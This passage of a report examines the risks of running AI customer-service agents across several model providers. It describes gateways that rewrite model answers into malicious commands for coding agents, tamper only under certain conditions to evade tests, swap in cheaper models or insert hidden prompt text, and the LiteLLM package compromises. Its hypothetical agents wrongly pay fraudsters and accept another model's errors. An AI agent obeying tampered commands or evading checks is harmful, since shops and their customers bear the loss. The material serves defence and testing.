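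PayPal had this problem with an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products. *PayPal says its AI assistant went from 43% to 95% accuracy* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the agent at first took about 15 seconds to answer. PayPal tried a smaller model, which was faster but less accurate. Fine-tuning it for shopping improved its accuracy, but not enough, and PayPal later decided to fine-tune less. Fine-tuning takes a specialist team, and Marshall quotes Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, as saying that "when there's a new model, you have to now fine-tune again".

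PayPal prefers to invest in knowledge that it can keep outside the model. Its internal data assistant answered 43% of questions correctly until the company added a separate store of business knowledge, with approved database queries and methods for investigating common questions. Accuracy then rose to 95%. Zhang hopes to switch to better models without changing this store. The accuracy gain doesn't show whether that would work, because PayPal used the same model throughout.

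PayPal also found that it couldn't always let an agent decide when to consult stored knowledge, so in one workflow its software forces the lookup at a set step. The shop's software could likewise fetch the order record before every refund, whichever model handles the claim.

The evidence is mixed on whether instructions optimised for one model help another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that system prompts reused this way mostly had no effect or worsened results, with an average loss of 1.4% in accuracy. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that, on chess puzzles, one model's prompt helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16.

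In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Verint, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They considered eleven models and dropped two from OpenAI that couldn't keep to the required output format. The old instructions worked "surprisingly well" with the others, and three ways of adapting them to one of Amazon's models brought no clear improvement.

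Two models given the same instructions declined to answer at different rates. Verint tells the model to answer "I don't know" when its sources don't contain the answer. Claude 3 Haiku did this on 11.7% of Verint's own test questions and 5.5% of a set of public ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku did it less often on Verint's questions (4.3%) and more often on the public ones (8.0%). Each percentage represents 16 answers or fewer, so chance could explain some of the difference.

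All these studies measured accuracy. Instructions that carry over well on average could still lose the one sentence that stops a model from paying a persistent fraudster, and an accuracy test wouldn't detect the loss.

### How much work companies report

In an October 2026 survey from the technology news site VentureBeat, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced a live model in the past year. Marshall reports that 70% of this group said the change took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. The new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55% of the group. The other 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model.

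The sample was probably small. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports 101 self-selected respondents for the June wave of its survey on agent orchestration. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that 162 companies named their main platform in August. If the October sample was similar in size, the 45% is a share of only about 50 to 75 companies that had replaced a model. Even with random selection, the margin of error would be plus or minus 11 to 14 percentage points.

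VentureBeat asked about performance, not safety. A company whose new model answered faster and more accurately would be among the satisfied 55% even if the model also paid more bad refunds. The survey also doesn't separate changes of provider from upgrades to a newer model from the same provider. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, got a similar result when it asked about moves between AI platforms. Of those who had tried one, 58% said it failed or took far more effort than expected.

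A shop that keeps both models after the switch has to make changes to its agent twice. If the manager wants the agent to ask for a photograph before every refund, the engineers have to write and test that change for A and then for B. tianpan.co's *Two Model Vendors, One Feature*, an engineer's blog post, relays one team's estimate that this added 20% to 30% to development time. The figure is second-hand and comes from a single team, but any deployer that keeps two models and tests its changes would have the same extra work.

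### The testing burden

Suppose the shop wants evidence that a model discloses a customer's address on fewer than 0.1% of messages. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no disclosures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop looks for the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

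The rule applies to failures the shop expects never to see, but bad refunds are common enough to measure directly. If the true rate were 2%, 3,000 trials would produce about 60 bad refunds, enough to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point.

If a provider releases four new versions a year and the shop adopts them all, the yearly totals are as follows.

| What the shop tests | Separate tests | Trials |
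|---|---|---|
| One provider's releases | 4 | 12,000 |
| Three providers' releases | 12 | 36,000 |
| Six handoffs among three models, once | 6 | 18,000 |
| Every handoff that a new release affects | 48 | 144,000 |

Three models have six possible handoffs, because either model in a pair can take over from the other. Testing each model on its own can't replace testing the handoffs, since Khraishi and colleagues found that part of a handoff's effect is specific to the pair. Each new release also changes four of the six handoffs, which is the basis for the last row. Few shops would run 144,000 trials, but a shop can avoid most of them by keeping each customer with one model until the claim is closed.

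The assumption of four releases could be too high or too low. Verint has had to replace models about every 12 months. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel showing that models have a half-life of six weeks. A team that changed its model every six weeks would need about 26,000 trials a year with one provider and 78,000 with three.

A single provider's updates also force the shop to retest. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the search company Tursio's move from one OpenAI model to another. With Tursio's old prompts, GPT-4.1 failed 2% of tests that the original GPT-4 model had passed, and GPT-4.5 Preview failed 2.7%. One reason was that GPT-4.1 interpreted instructions more literally and no longer filled in steps that the prompts had left unstated. The effect of an instruction to "use judgement in other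 cases" could change in the same way.

The fair comparison is therefore the extra work, which is 24,000 trials a year for the second and third providers, plus any handoffs. The shop can cut those 24,000 trials to 6,000 by keeping its two spare models on fixed versions and testing each once a year, but only as long as the providers keep those versions available. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the usual time between a version's release and its retirement at 12 to 18 months. Some of the extra testing also replaces work that the shop would otherwise do in a hurry when A's provider retires a model.

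### Why 3,000 trials may not be enough

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier's template, as separate trials. Similarly, if the shop writes 100 claims and rewords each one 30 times, it may learn little more than it would from 100 trials.

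Marking the answers is another difficulty. At a minute each, a member of staff would need 600 hours to mark 36,000 trials. An AI model can mark them faster but will miss some failures. On Verint's own questions, the best automated marker that Casey and colleagues tried accepted an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers (plausible range 19% to 58%). If a marker misses that share of address disclosures, the shop needs about 4,800 clean trials to reach the same 0.1% bound.

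Casey and colleagues correct for these errors by having people mark a sample, and they reuse the correction for every later model. This saves work but assumes that the automated marker misses each model's errors equally often. Kim and colleagues found that a marking model overrated models from its own provider, which gives reason to doubt that assumption.

Published tests are too small to catch rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight collections of harmful prompts, the largest with 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of passing one well-known collection of 313 prompts without a failure.

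The shop also can't simply rely on the providers' own clean results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported rate of 0% may come without the number of trials or be a small rate rounded down. Anthropic's figure in that audit counts tasks, and the model had 30 attempts at each, so the number of tasks isn't the number of independent trials.

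### When the budget is fixed

Suppose the shop can afford 12,000 trials a year however many providers it uses, and divides them equally among its tests.

| Models in the pool | Trials per test | Upper bound after a clean test | Chance of missing a flaw that appears once in 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Two | 1,500 | 0.2% | 22% |
| Three | 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| Three, with six handoffs tested once | 667 | 0.45% | 51% |

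If each release has a 10% chance of such a flaw, an average of 0.5% of messages go to a model with an undetected flaw when the shop uses one provider, and 3.7% when it uses three. The shop is about seven times as exposed with three providers, even though none of the new models is worse than the old one.

The smaller tests still provide some assurance about the shop as a whole. If the shop divides its messages evenly among three models, and each passes 1,000 trials without a failure, the combined results bound the average failure rate at 0.1%. They don't bound any single model's rate that tightly, and model C's own rate is what matters if an outage sends every customer to C or a fraudster finds out how to reach it.

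Having B review A's work makes better use of a fixed testing budget, because both must fail before the agent wrongly releases an address. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a way to bound the rate of such joint failures by testing each part separately, without assuming that the parts fail independently. The method adds up the clean trials of all the parts that would have to fail together. With 1,500 clean trials each, A and B have a joint bound of 0.1%, the same as one model with 3,000. The shop must test A and B on different messages, and it must test B as a reviewer.

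The shop can also give a less tested model less power. If B only answers questions during A's outages and staff approve every refund, B can't pay a fraudster by itself. The shop might then accept an upper bound of 1% on B's error rate, which takes about 300 error-free trials to establish. Customers wait longer for refunds while A is down, but the shop no longer has to test B as thoroughly as A.

### Written requirements and a gate for updates

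A deployer that tests several models needs a rule for deciding which results are good enough. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes one with three parts. The deployer writes down how the model must behave, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. It groups its test cases by kind of risk and runs each case several times. It then compares each group's results with the group's threshold and adopts the update only if every group passes. If one fails, the deployer adapts the instructions, changes the workflow or activates a fallback, then tests again.

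In one example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of tests on database work, produce the required format every time and commit no security violations. The shop could require that a model pay bad refunds on at most 2% of messages, wrongly refuse at most 5% of genuine claims and disclose no addresses in 3,000 trials. These requirements describe what the shop will accept, so it can write them once and apply them to every provider. A failover model must meet these requirements before the shop puts it on standby.

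Testing each group of messages separately can reveal faults that an average hides. Suppose a new version lowers the rate of bad refunds from 2% to 1.5% overall but raises it from 2% to 8% for messages about recalled products, which make up 5% of the total. If the shop had a separate threshold for recalls, it would reject the update despite the better average.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven of Anthropic's models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times. Results for database and authentication tasks were fairly stable across models, while results for tasks that required a fixed output format varied more. One database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The trial was small and done by hand through the web interface, and Chishti and colleagues call it exploratory.

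They also admit that they set the thresholds by intuition, and choosing them well is hard. A requirement of no security violations is not very informative unless it specifies the number of trials, since even 125 independent runs without a violation would leave an upper bound of 2.4% on the violation rate. A demanding test can also reject good models. A model that discloses an address once in 5,000 messages, a fifth of the shop's 0.1% limit, still has a 45% chance of at least one disclosure in 3,000 trials. The shop can allow one failure and keep the same bound if it plans about 4,700 trials from the start.

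A gate can stop only the updates that a deployer can refuse, and providers sometimes change a model, or the systems that run it, without changing its name. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems affected Claude Sonnet 4, and one of them misrouted up to 16% of requests. The shop can look for such changes by repeating a small set of tests every day. With a hundred test messages a day, it would soon detect a rise in bad refunds from 2% to 10%, but it would take weeks to detect a failure that occurs once in 1,000 messages.

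Some companies have become reluctant to rely on automated tests alone. In July 2026, 75% of companies with autonomous agents let them change live systems based on automated test results without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect different respondents.

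### One filter and one test suite for every model

The shop might avoid much of the duplication by using the same filter and tests for every model. A wrongful refund costs $40 whichever model approved it, so the shop has no reason to write separate requirements for each model.

With a shared test suite, the shop writes one set of cases instead of three but still runs all 36,000 trials. A suite built from A's failures may also miss B's. Tursio's set of 110 questions, for instance, includes variations on ones that its earlier models got wrong. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts until GPT-4.1 passed every regression test. A perfect score reached that way doesn't show how the model would do on new questions. The shop should hide some cases from its engineers while they adjust a model, and add cases from B's conversations.

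A shared filter saves more work, but it may catch a smaller share of some models' errors. Suppose that without a filter, model A would pay bad refunds on 2% of messages and model B on 5%. The shop developed its filter on A's replies, and it catches 95% of A's bad refunds but only 70% of B's. Bad refunds then get through on 0.1% of messages with A and 1.5% with B, so B's rate is 15 times A's, up from 2.5 times without the filter.

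Differences in format could cause this. An engineer described on tianpan.co sent the same 50 prompts to six models. One returned a list where the software expected a single item, and another added fields nobody had requested. A filter that reads one refund per reply could miss a second refund in a list. Filters that are language models need their own tests whenever their provider updates them. *AI Assurance* lists the safety check among the steps a deployer must revalidate.

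A shared filter is also a single point of failure. If it has a hidden flaw, such as approving any claim that quotes a recall notice, an attacker who learns the right phrase can use it whichever provider is answering. With a separate filter for each model, one such flaw would usually expose only part of the shop's traffic, but the shop would have to build and test more filters.

Sending every reply through one filter also reduces availability. Two providers with independent outages might both be down for only 13 minutes a year, as in the earlier calculation, but a filter that is down 0.1% of the time would cost the shop nearly nine hours a year. The shop could let replies through unfiltered during those hours, but its customers would then be using models that it considers unsafe without a filter.

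Fixed rules in ordinary software avoid most of these problems. The shop can allow one refund per order and require a person to approve any refund above $100. These rules check the payment instead of the model's wording, so the shop can test them thoroughly once, then use a few cases to confirm that each new model's payments pass through them. The rules can't judge whether a claim for a $40 kettle is genuine, and they don't prevent harmful advice, which involves no payment.

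## Risks in the software that connects the providers

What a company learns from testing its models applies to its application only if the application receives the models' answers unchanged. If a gateway sits between them, it has to relay those answers without errors or deliberate changes.

### How a gateway handles a request

When a customer reports a cracked kettle, the shop's application sends the conversation to the gateway, along with a key that the gateway issued. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway checks the key, picks an account with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the conversation. When the answer comes back, the gateway passes it to the application and records how much text the model processed.

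The shop's connection to the gateway and the gateway's connection to the provider are encrypted separately. The gateway decrypts the shop's message before encrypting it again for the provider, and does the same with the answer. In between, it holds everything as readable text, including the customer's address, the system prompt and any passwords that the agent's tools have returned.

A dishonest gateway can also change the model's answer. Suppose the model replies that the photograph looks forged and requests another. The gateway can replace this reply with a command to refund $40, and the shop's software will pay. This is a security failure rather than an alignment failure, because the model behaved well. But the shop's records would show that the agent paid a fraudster, so the shop might withdraw a good model.

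Altered answers are riskier when they go to an agent than to a person, because the agent's software may carry out an altered command at once, while a person would first have to be persuaded. Coding agents are the most exposed, since they often run commands with the programmer's own permissions. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested four of them (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) on realistic programming tasks, using 400 malicious changes that a gateway inserted into the models' answers. Without added safeguards, the agents' defence success rate was 0% for both crude and subtle changes. Using a list of permitted commands and having a language model review the answers both helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks.

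A reviewer sees only the altered answer, and the subtler changes included an explanation that matched the inserted command. The same weakness affects a shop that has model B check the refunds model A proposes. If both models' answers pass through one gateway, a dishonest gateway can change the proposed refund and then B's verdict on it.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

An honest gateway operator can unknowingly run malicious code. LiteLLM is free gateway software that many companies run on their own servers. Programmers usually install it from PyPI, the Python Package Index, which accounts for 15 to 20 million installs a week.

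The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that attackers released a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March 2026. LiteLLM scanned its own code with Trivy, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build system always installed the newest version of the scanner without verifying it. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's two founders say that the scanner shared an environment with the publishing tools, where every step had access to long-lived publishing credentials. They believe the attackers got those credentials through the malicious scanner.

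The attackers used them on 24 March.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | A laptop at the research company FutureSearch downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | Its owner forces it to restart after it fills with 11,000 processes |
| 11:40 | The engineer finds the malicious file |
| 11:58 | The engineer confirms that PyPI is still serving it and reports it |
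| About 13:10 | PyPI quarantines the package |

The exposure lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes from 10:39, which is too short. The engineer's log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records a fresh download of the malicious version at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI also gives 79 minutes as the time from upload to first report, so the two records match.

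The number of downloads depends on the period counted. FutureSearch (2026) counted 47,000 in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so neither figure is a count of victims. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

The malware collected passwords, access keys for cloud services and the settings that programs read when they start, where many companies keep their providers' keys. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also tried to install a back door and, where it could, to spread to other computers in the same cluster. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the flood of processes that exposed the malware was a bug. The malware ran whenever Python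 started and started Python itself, so it kept launching new copies, and without this bug it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A code editor plugin needed LiteLLM and fetched the latest version that morning, without the engineer choosing to install it. LiteLLM's official ready-made server image was safe because its builders had specified an exact version of every component.

### The second compromise

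After March, LiteLLM began separating its build steps, replacing long-lived credentials and signing its releases. On 21 October, attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which LiteLLM's own release system built and signed.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. Staff soon noticed and removed it from view, but never cancelled it. On 10 October the attackers used it to obtain a token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories, then stole tokens from two more engineers. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster. The attackers could therefore start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. Wang notes that they could have removed the rule themselves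 anyway.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes and in the server images for nearly an hour longer. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that image labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious version, so companies that the official image had protected in March could be exposed this time. The malware also read providers' keys directly from the gateway's database. Wang found that when the attackers searched LiteLLM's own systems, they mainly looked for keys to AI providers.

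Both known payloads stole credentials and opened back doors. Neither account describes changes to models' answers, though code inside a gateway could alter them.

### Gateways that tamper on purpose

Some companies run gateways that resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount. Researchers call these services routers or relays. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 428 of them. According to Fu and colleagues' account of the results, nine (about 2%) inserted malicious commands into answers, 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them, and two adapted their behaviour to avoid detection.

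A gateway can also limit its tampering to certain conditions, such as when a message contains a particular word or after it has handled a set number of requests. If it alters only orders above $1,000, a shop that tests it with 3,000 messages about $40 kettles will not detect the tampering.

A later audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), screened 3,332 answers about code and software set-up from gateways in a sample of 20 and confirmed no malicious insertions. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' count, because if 2.1% of gateways tamper, a random sample of 20 has a 65% chance of containing none that do. The audit's requests were also separate and harmless, so they might not have triggered an attack aimed at agents with valuable credentials.

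Four of the gateways also returned commands to use a tool when the request had forbidden tool use. None did so when Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. A shop that turns off its agent's refund tool for customers who are only browsing should still make its own software reject refund commands in those conversations.

### Not knowing which model answered

A gateway can send the shop's request to a cheaper model and put the expensive model's name on the answer. This bears more directly on alignment than theft does, because customers may not be getting the model that the shop tested. If the shop has measured a bad-refund rate of 2% for A and the gateway substitutes a model that pays bad refunds on 5% of messages, the 2% figure is still correct for A but understates the rate in the shop's actual service.

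Wu and colleagues tested for this in gateways that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked the gateways factual questions that the genuine models answer correctly and several cheaper models get wrong, then compared the answers with those they got directly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Gateway's price | Gateways tested | Answers differed from the official model's |
|---|---|---|
| Below the official price | 10 | 7 |
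| The same or higher | 10 | 2 |

The evidence for a link with price is only suggestive, because a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if price made no difference, and the sample was not random. In the second round, seven of 35 combinations of gateway and model switched between passing and failing, so a business that checked its gateway once would not know whether the result still held a few weeks later.

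A gateway can use the right model and still give different answers, because it may have changed the settings, reused stored answers or added its own instructions. For identical requests, five gateways reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) than the official services did. Wu and colleagues could check the balance at one of these gateways, and there the customer paid for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether the gateway had added hidden text or only inflated the count. Hidden text would be more worrying for the shop, because the model would be reading the refund policy alongside instructions that nobody at the shop had seen.

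Partial substitution is much harder to detect than full substitution. Suppose the official model gets 90% of the test questions right and the substitute gets 60%. If the gateway always substitutes, the shop must send each service about 30 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If it substitutes on one request in ten, the gateway's accuracy falls only to 87%, and the shop must send each service about 1,800 questions. A gateway that recognises the test questions can also avoid detection by sending just those to the official model.

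### What several providers add

A company with one provider can also use a gateway, for billing or to limit its staff's spending. It then faces the same risks of tampering, poisoned updates and unannounced substitution as a company with three. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that some customers' safety filters caused its logs to record access keys in readable form. This could also have happened to a customer with one provider.

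Other faults come from making different services look alike. In its incident reports, LiteLLM (2026) describes a July change to how its gateway rearranged requests for Claude models hosted by Amazon. The answers stayed correct, but the change disabled most of the discount for repeated text, and some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. In February, follow-up requests failed when the gateway moved them between OpenAI accounts, because OpenAI had encrypted the model's earlier reasoning for the first account. Both kinds of fault can also affect a company that uses only one provider's models, if it uses them through several hosts or accounts.

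The shop would notice a failed request and, eventually, a higher bill. If the software dropped one sentence from the system prompt during translation, the fault would be harder to spot, because bad refunds could increase without any error message.

Failover adds its own risk of failure because the code that handles a failed provider runs mostly when something is already wrong. In September, a provider kept failing for one LiteLLM customer while a database the gateway used was also unreachable. The gateway kept retrying, and its record of the failed attempts grew until the servers ran out of memory and the customer's platform went down.

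| Risk | One provider through a gateway | Several providers, connected directly | Several providers through one gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway operator can read or alter traffic | Yes | No | Yes |
| A poisoned gateway update | Yes | No | Yes |
| A gateway substitutes another model | Yes | No | Yes, and changes of model are routine, so it is harder to notice |
| One theft takes every provider's key | There is only one provider's key | If the shop stores the keys together | Yes |
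| Faults in translating between formats | Few | In the shop's own code | Yes |

A spare provider is a less reliable backup if a thief steals several keys at once. The thief can use up the request limits on every account, or misuse the accounts until the providers close them. When the shop discovers the theft, it has to cancel all its keys, so its main model and its backup both stop working until it has new ones.

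### Defences and their limits

If the shop connects to each provider directly, no intermediary can read or change the traffic, except any company that hosts the model. But the shop then has to write and maintain its own code for switching, and it still depends on outside software. In May 2026, for example, attackers published a malicious version of the provider Mistral's own Python package. The LiteLLM gateway was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral without using that package (LiteLLM, 2026). On that occasion, a company using the gateway was safer than one that had installed Mistral's software.

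A deployer that keeps a gateway can fix it at one version and record a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. It can also wait a few days before installing anything new. A three-day wait, the example PyPI gives, would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, since each was gone within three hours.

Staying on an old version is also risky. In March LiteLLM advised users to stay on a safe version such as 1.82.6. In April it disclosed that 1.82.6 had a flaw that let anyone who could reach a gateway read its database. The security company Sysdig (2026) saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's public database. PyPI therefore recommends pairing the delay with a tool that installs security fixes immediately.

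A valid signature on a software release can't show that the code is harmless. The October release had a genuine signature because the attackers had taken over the system that signs releases. But if LiteLLM had been signing its releases in March, the lack of a signature would have exposed that month's packages.

Providers could also sign their answers. If a gateway changed a refusal into a refund, the signature would no longer match, and the shop's software could reject the answer. Fu and colleagues conclude that this kind of protection has to come from the provider, because checks by the customer fell short. The signature would have to cover the commands and the model's name as well as the visible text. It would also have to tie the answer to the request, or the gateway could reuse a genuine answer from another customer's claim. A gateway that translates answers into a common format would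 have to pass on the signed originals too. Signing would not stop the gateway from reading the conversation.

Protected hardware guards against reading as well as alteration, without the provider's help. Some processors have a sealed area, called an enclave, whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. Xie and colleagues built a gateway called AEGIS that handles conversations only inside an enclave. Before sending anything, the shop's software checks a fingerprint of the code running there. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack they tested, including conditional tampering and credential theft, and added about six milliseconds to each request.

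The fingerprint only identifies the code, so someone still has to read it and decide whether it is safe. Xie and colleagues kept the sensitive part to 851 lines to make this practical. When they planted ten faults in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. AEGIS is small partly because it leaves out translation between providers' formats, which is much of what companies want a gateway for. Its guarantees also depend on the hardware having no exploitable flaws and the provider being honest. AEGIS can show that a request reached the provider unchanged, but not which model the provider then used, and providers do redirect some requests to other models.

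A simpler precaution is to enforce fixed limits on the application's side of the gateway. The payment system, for example, should enforce the $100 limit on refunds, because a gateway that alters commands could also ignore a limit it was meant to enforce. The payment system would then reject a command for $900, whoever wrote it. An altered command for $40 would still go through, so the shop should also compare a sample of refunds with the provider's records of its answers, if the provider keeps them.

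## Who is responsible when several providers are involved

Checking a refund against the provider's records is harder after a failover, because several companies then hold parts of the conversation. The companies may also disagree about who caused a mistake.

Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund a damaged $90 coffee machine she bought fourteen months ago. The shop covers damage for twelve months, and its instructions tell the agent to check for earlier refunds before paying. Model A tells her that the coverage lasts two years. A's provider then returns an error, and a third company's gateway sends the conversation to another provider's model, B. The gateway drops the sentence about earlier refunds while converting the instructions into B's format. B orders the refund based on A's answer, and the payment system pays because the amount is below $100. The shop had already refunded this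 machine in March, which its accountant notices five weeks later.

| Step | Who could have prevented it | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| A promises two years' cover | A's provider, through training; the shop, through testing | A's provider, the gateway company and the shop |
| The gateway switches to B | The shop, which could have made B restart from the order record | The gateway company |
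| The gateway drops a sentence | The gateway company | The gateway company and B's provider |
| B orders the refund | B's provider, through training; the shop, by testing handoffs | B's provider, the gateway company and the shop |
| The payment system pays | The shop, whose software could have looked for an earlier refund | The shop |

EU law would not normally oblige anyone to tell a regulator at any of these steps. If the gateway company knew of the fault, a contract might oblige it to tell the shop.

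The records may be gone within five weeks. If both providers delete requests after 30 days and the gateway company keeps only times and costs, nobody can show that a sentence went missing. The shop would check its own instructions, find them correct and blame B. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, notes that each organisation in such a chain can add instructions but sees only its own.

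### The problem of many hands

Correcting any one of these mistakes might have stopped the refund, so each company can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Two common answers are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and chosen.

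Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, gives the test in more detail. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they were not acting under compulsion or in ignorance. Who is responsible therefore depends largely on how one describes the outcome. No single person caused "the improper refund", but an engineer at the gateway company wrote the faulty conversion, and a manager at the shop approved failover to B without testing handoffs. Ignorance only partly excuses the manager. Nobody could have foreseen this particular customer, but a competent manager should expect that a second model will sometimes treat the first one's mistakes as correct.

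Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to name individuals. Its report listed failures without identifying who had failed, so readers could not tell which jobs to redesign. An incident report that gives the cause only as "a configuration error" has the same defect.

Even a full list of individual faults can fail to account for all of the harm, as with a large oil spill. Thompson therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance and hold them responsible for how the work is organised. The shop could make one person responsible for approving every model in the pool, the failover rule and each gateway update. As Thompson admits, this adds another person to the process, though one with a defined job. The shop's overseer still can't order another company to keep its logs.

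The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and listed three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, finds that machine learning raises new difficulties with all four barriers.

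The people in these accounts mostly belong to one organisation. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the problem to chains of companies that each control one part of a service. Typically nobody controls the whole chain, and it may differ each time the service runs, so the full chain may be clear only after the outcome. Failover fits this description closely. If either of two models can answer each turn, a six-turn conversation has 64 possible sequences of models.

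Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but little beyond that. A shop that calls one provider directly is in a chain of two companies that know each other. Adding a second provider and a gateway makes four, and A's provider may not know that B took over A's conversation. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on how organisations in the supply chain connect as relatively underdeveloped.

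### Who answers to the customer

The customer's position is simpler because she dealt only with the shop. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A shop that blamed B or the gateway would probably be held responsible too.

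The shop may still have a claim against this customer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a model law on automated contracts from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. The model law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. This customer should have realised it, having already received $90 for the same machine. The model law is a template for national legislation, so it binds nobody until a country adopts it.

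Recovering the money from a supplier is harder. Cobbe and colleagues report that providers commonly use standard contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services. Nobody would sue over $90, but if the gateway dropped the same sentence in 1,000 conversations and each led to a $90 refund, the shop would lose $90,000 and it would matter how blame was divided.

Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible but also hold its suppliers accountable. They would consider what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the coffee-machine case, the gateway company controlled the conversion but didn't know how important the refund policy was, while the shop knew the policy but couldn't see the conversion.

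### What the EU's AI Act assigns

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses "provider" for more than the companies that develop models. The definition reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, also covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The shop built its agent and put its own name on it, so the shop is probably the system's provider as well as its deployer. If it had bought a finished agent under a vendor's name, the vendor would be the system provider.

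Most of the Act's duties for such systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and not to refunding coffee machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Since August 2025, however, model providers have had to document their models' abilities and limits for companies that build on them.

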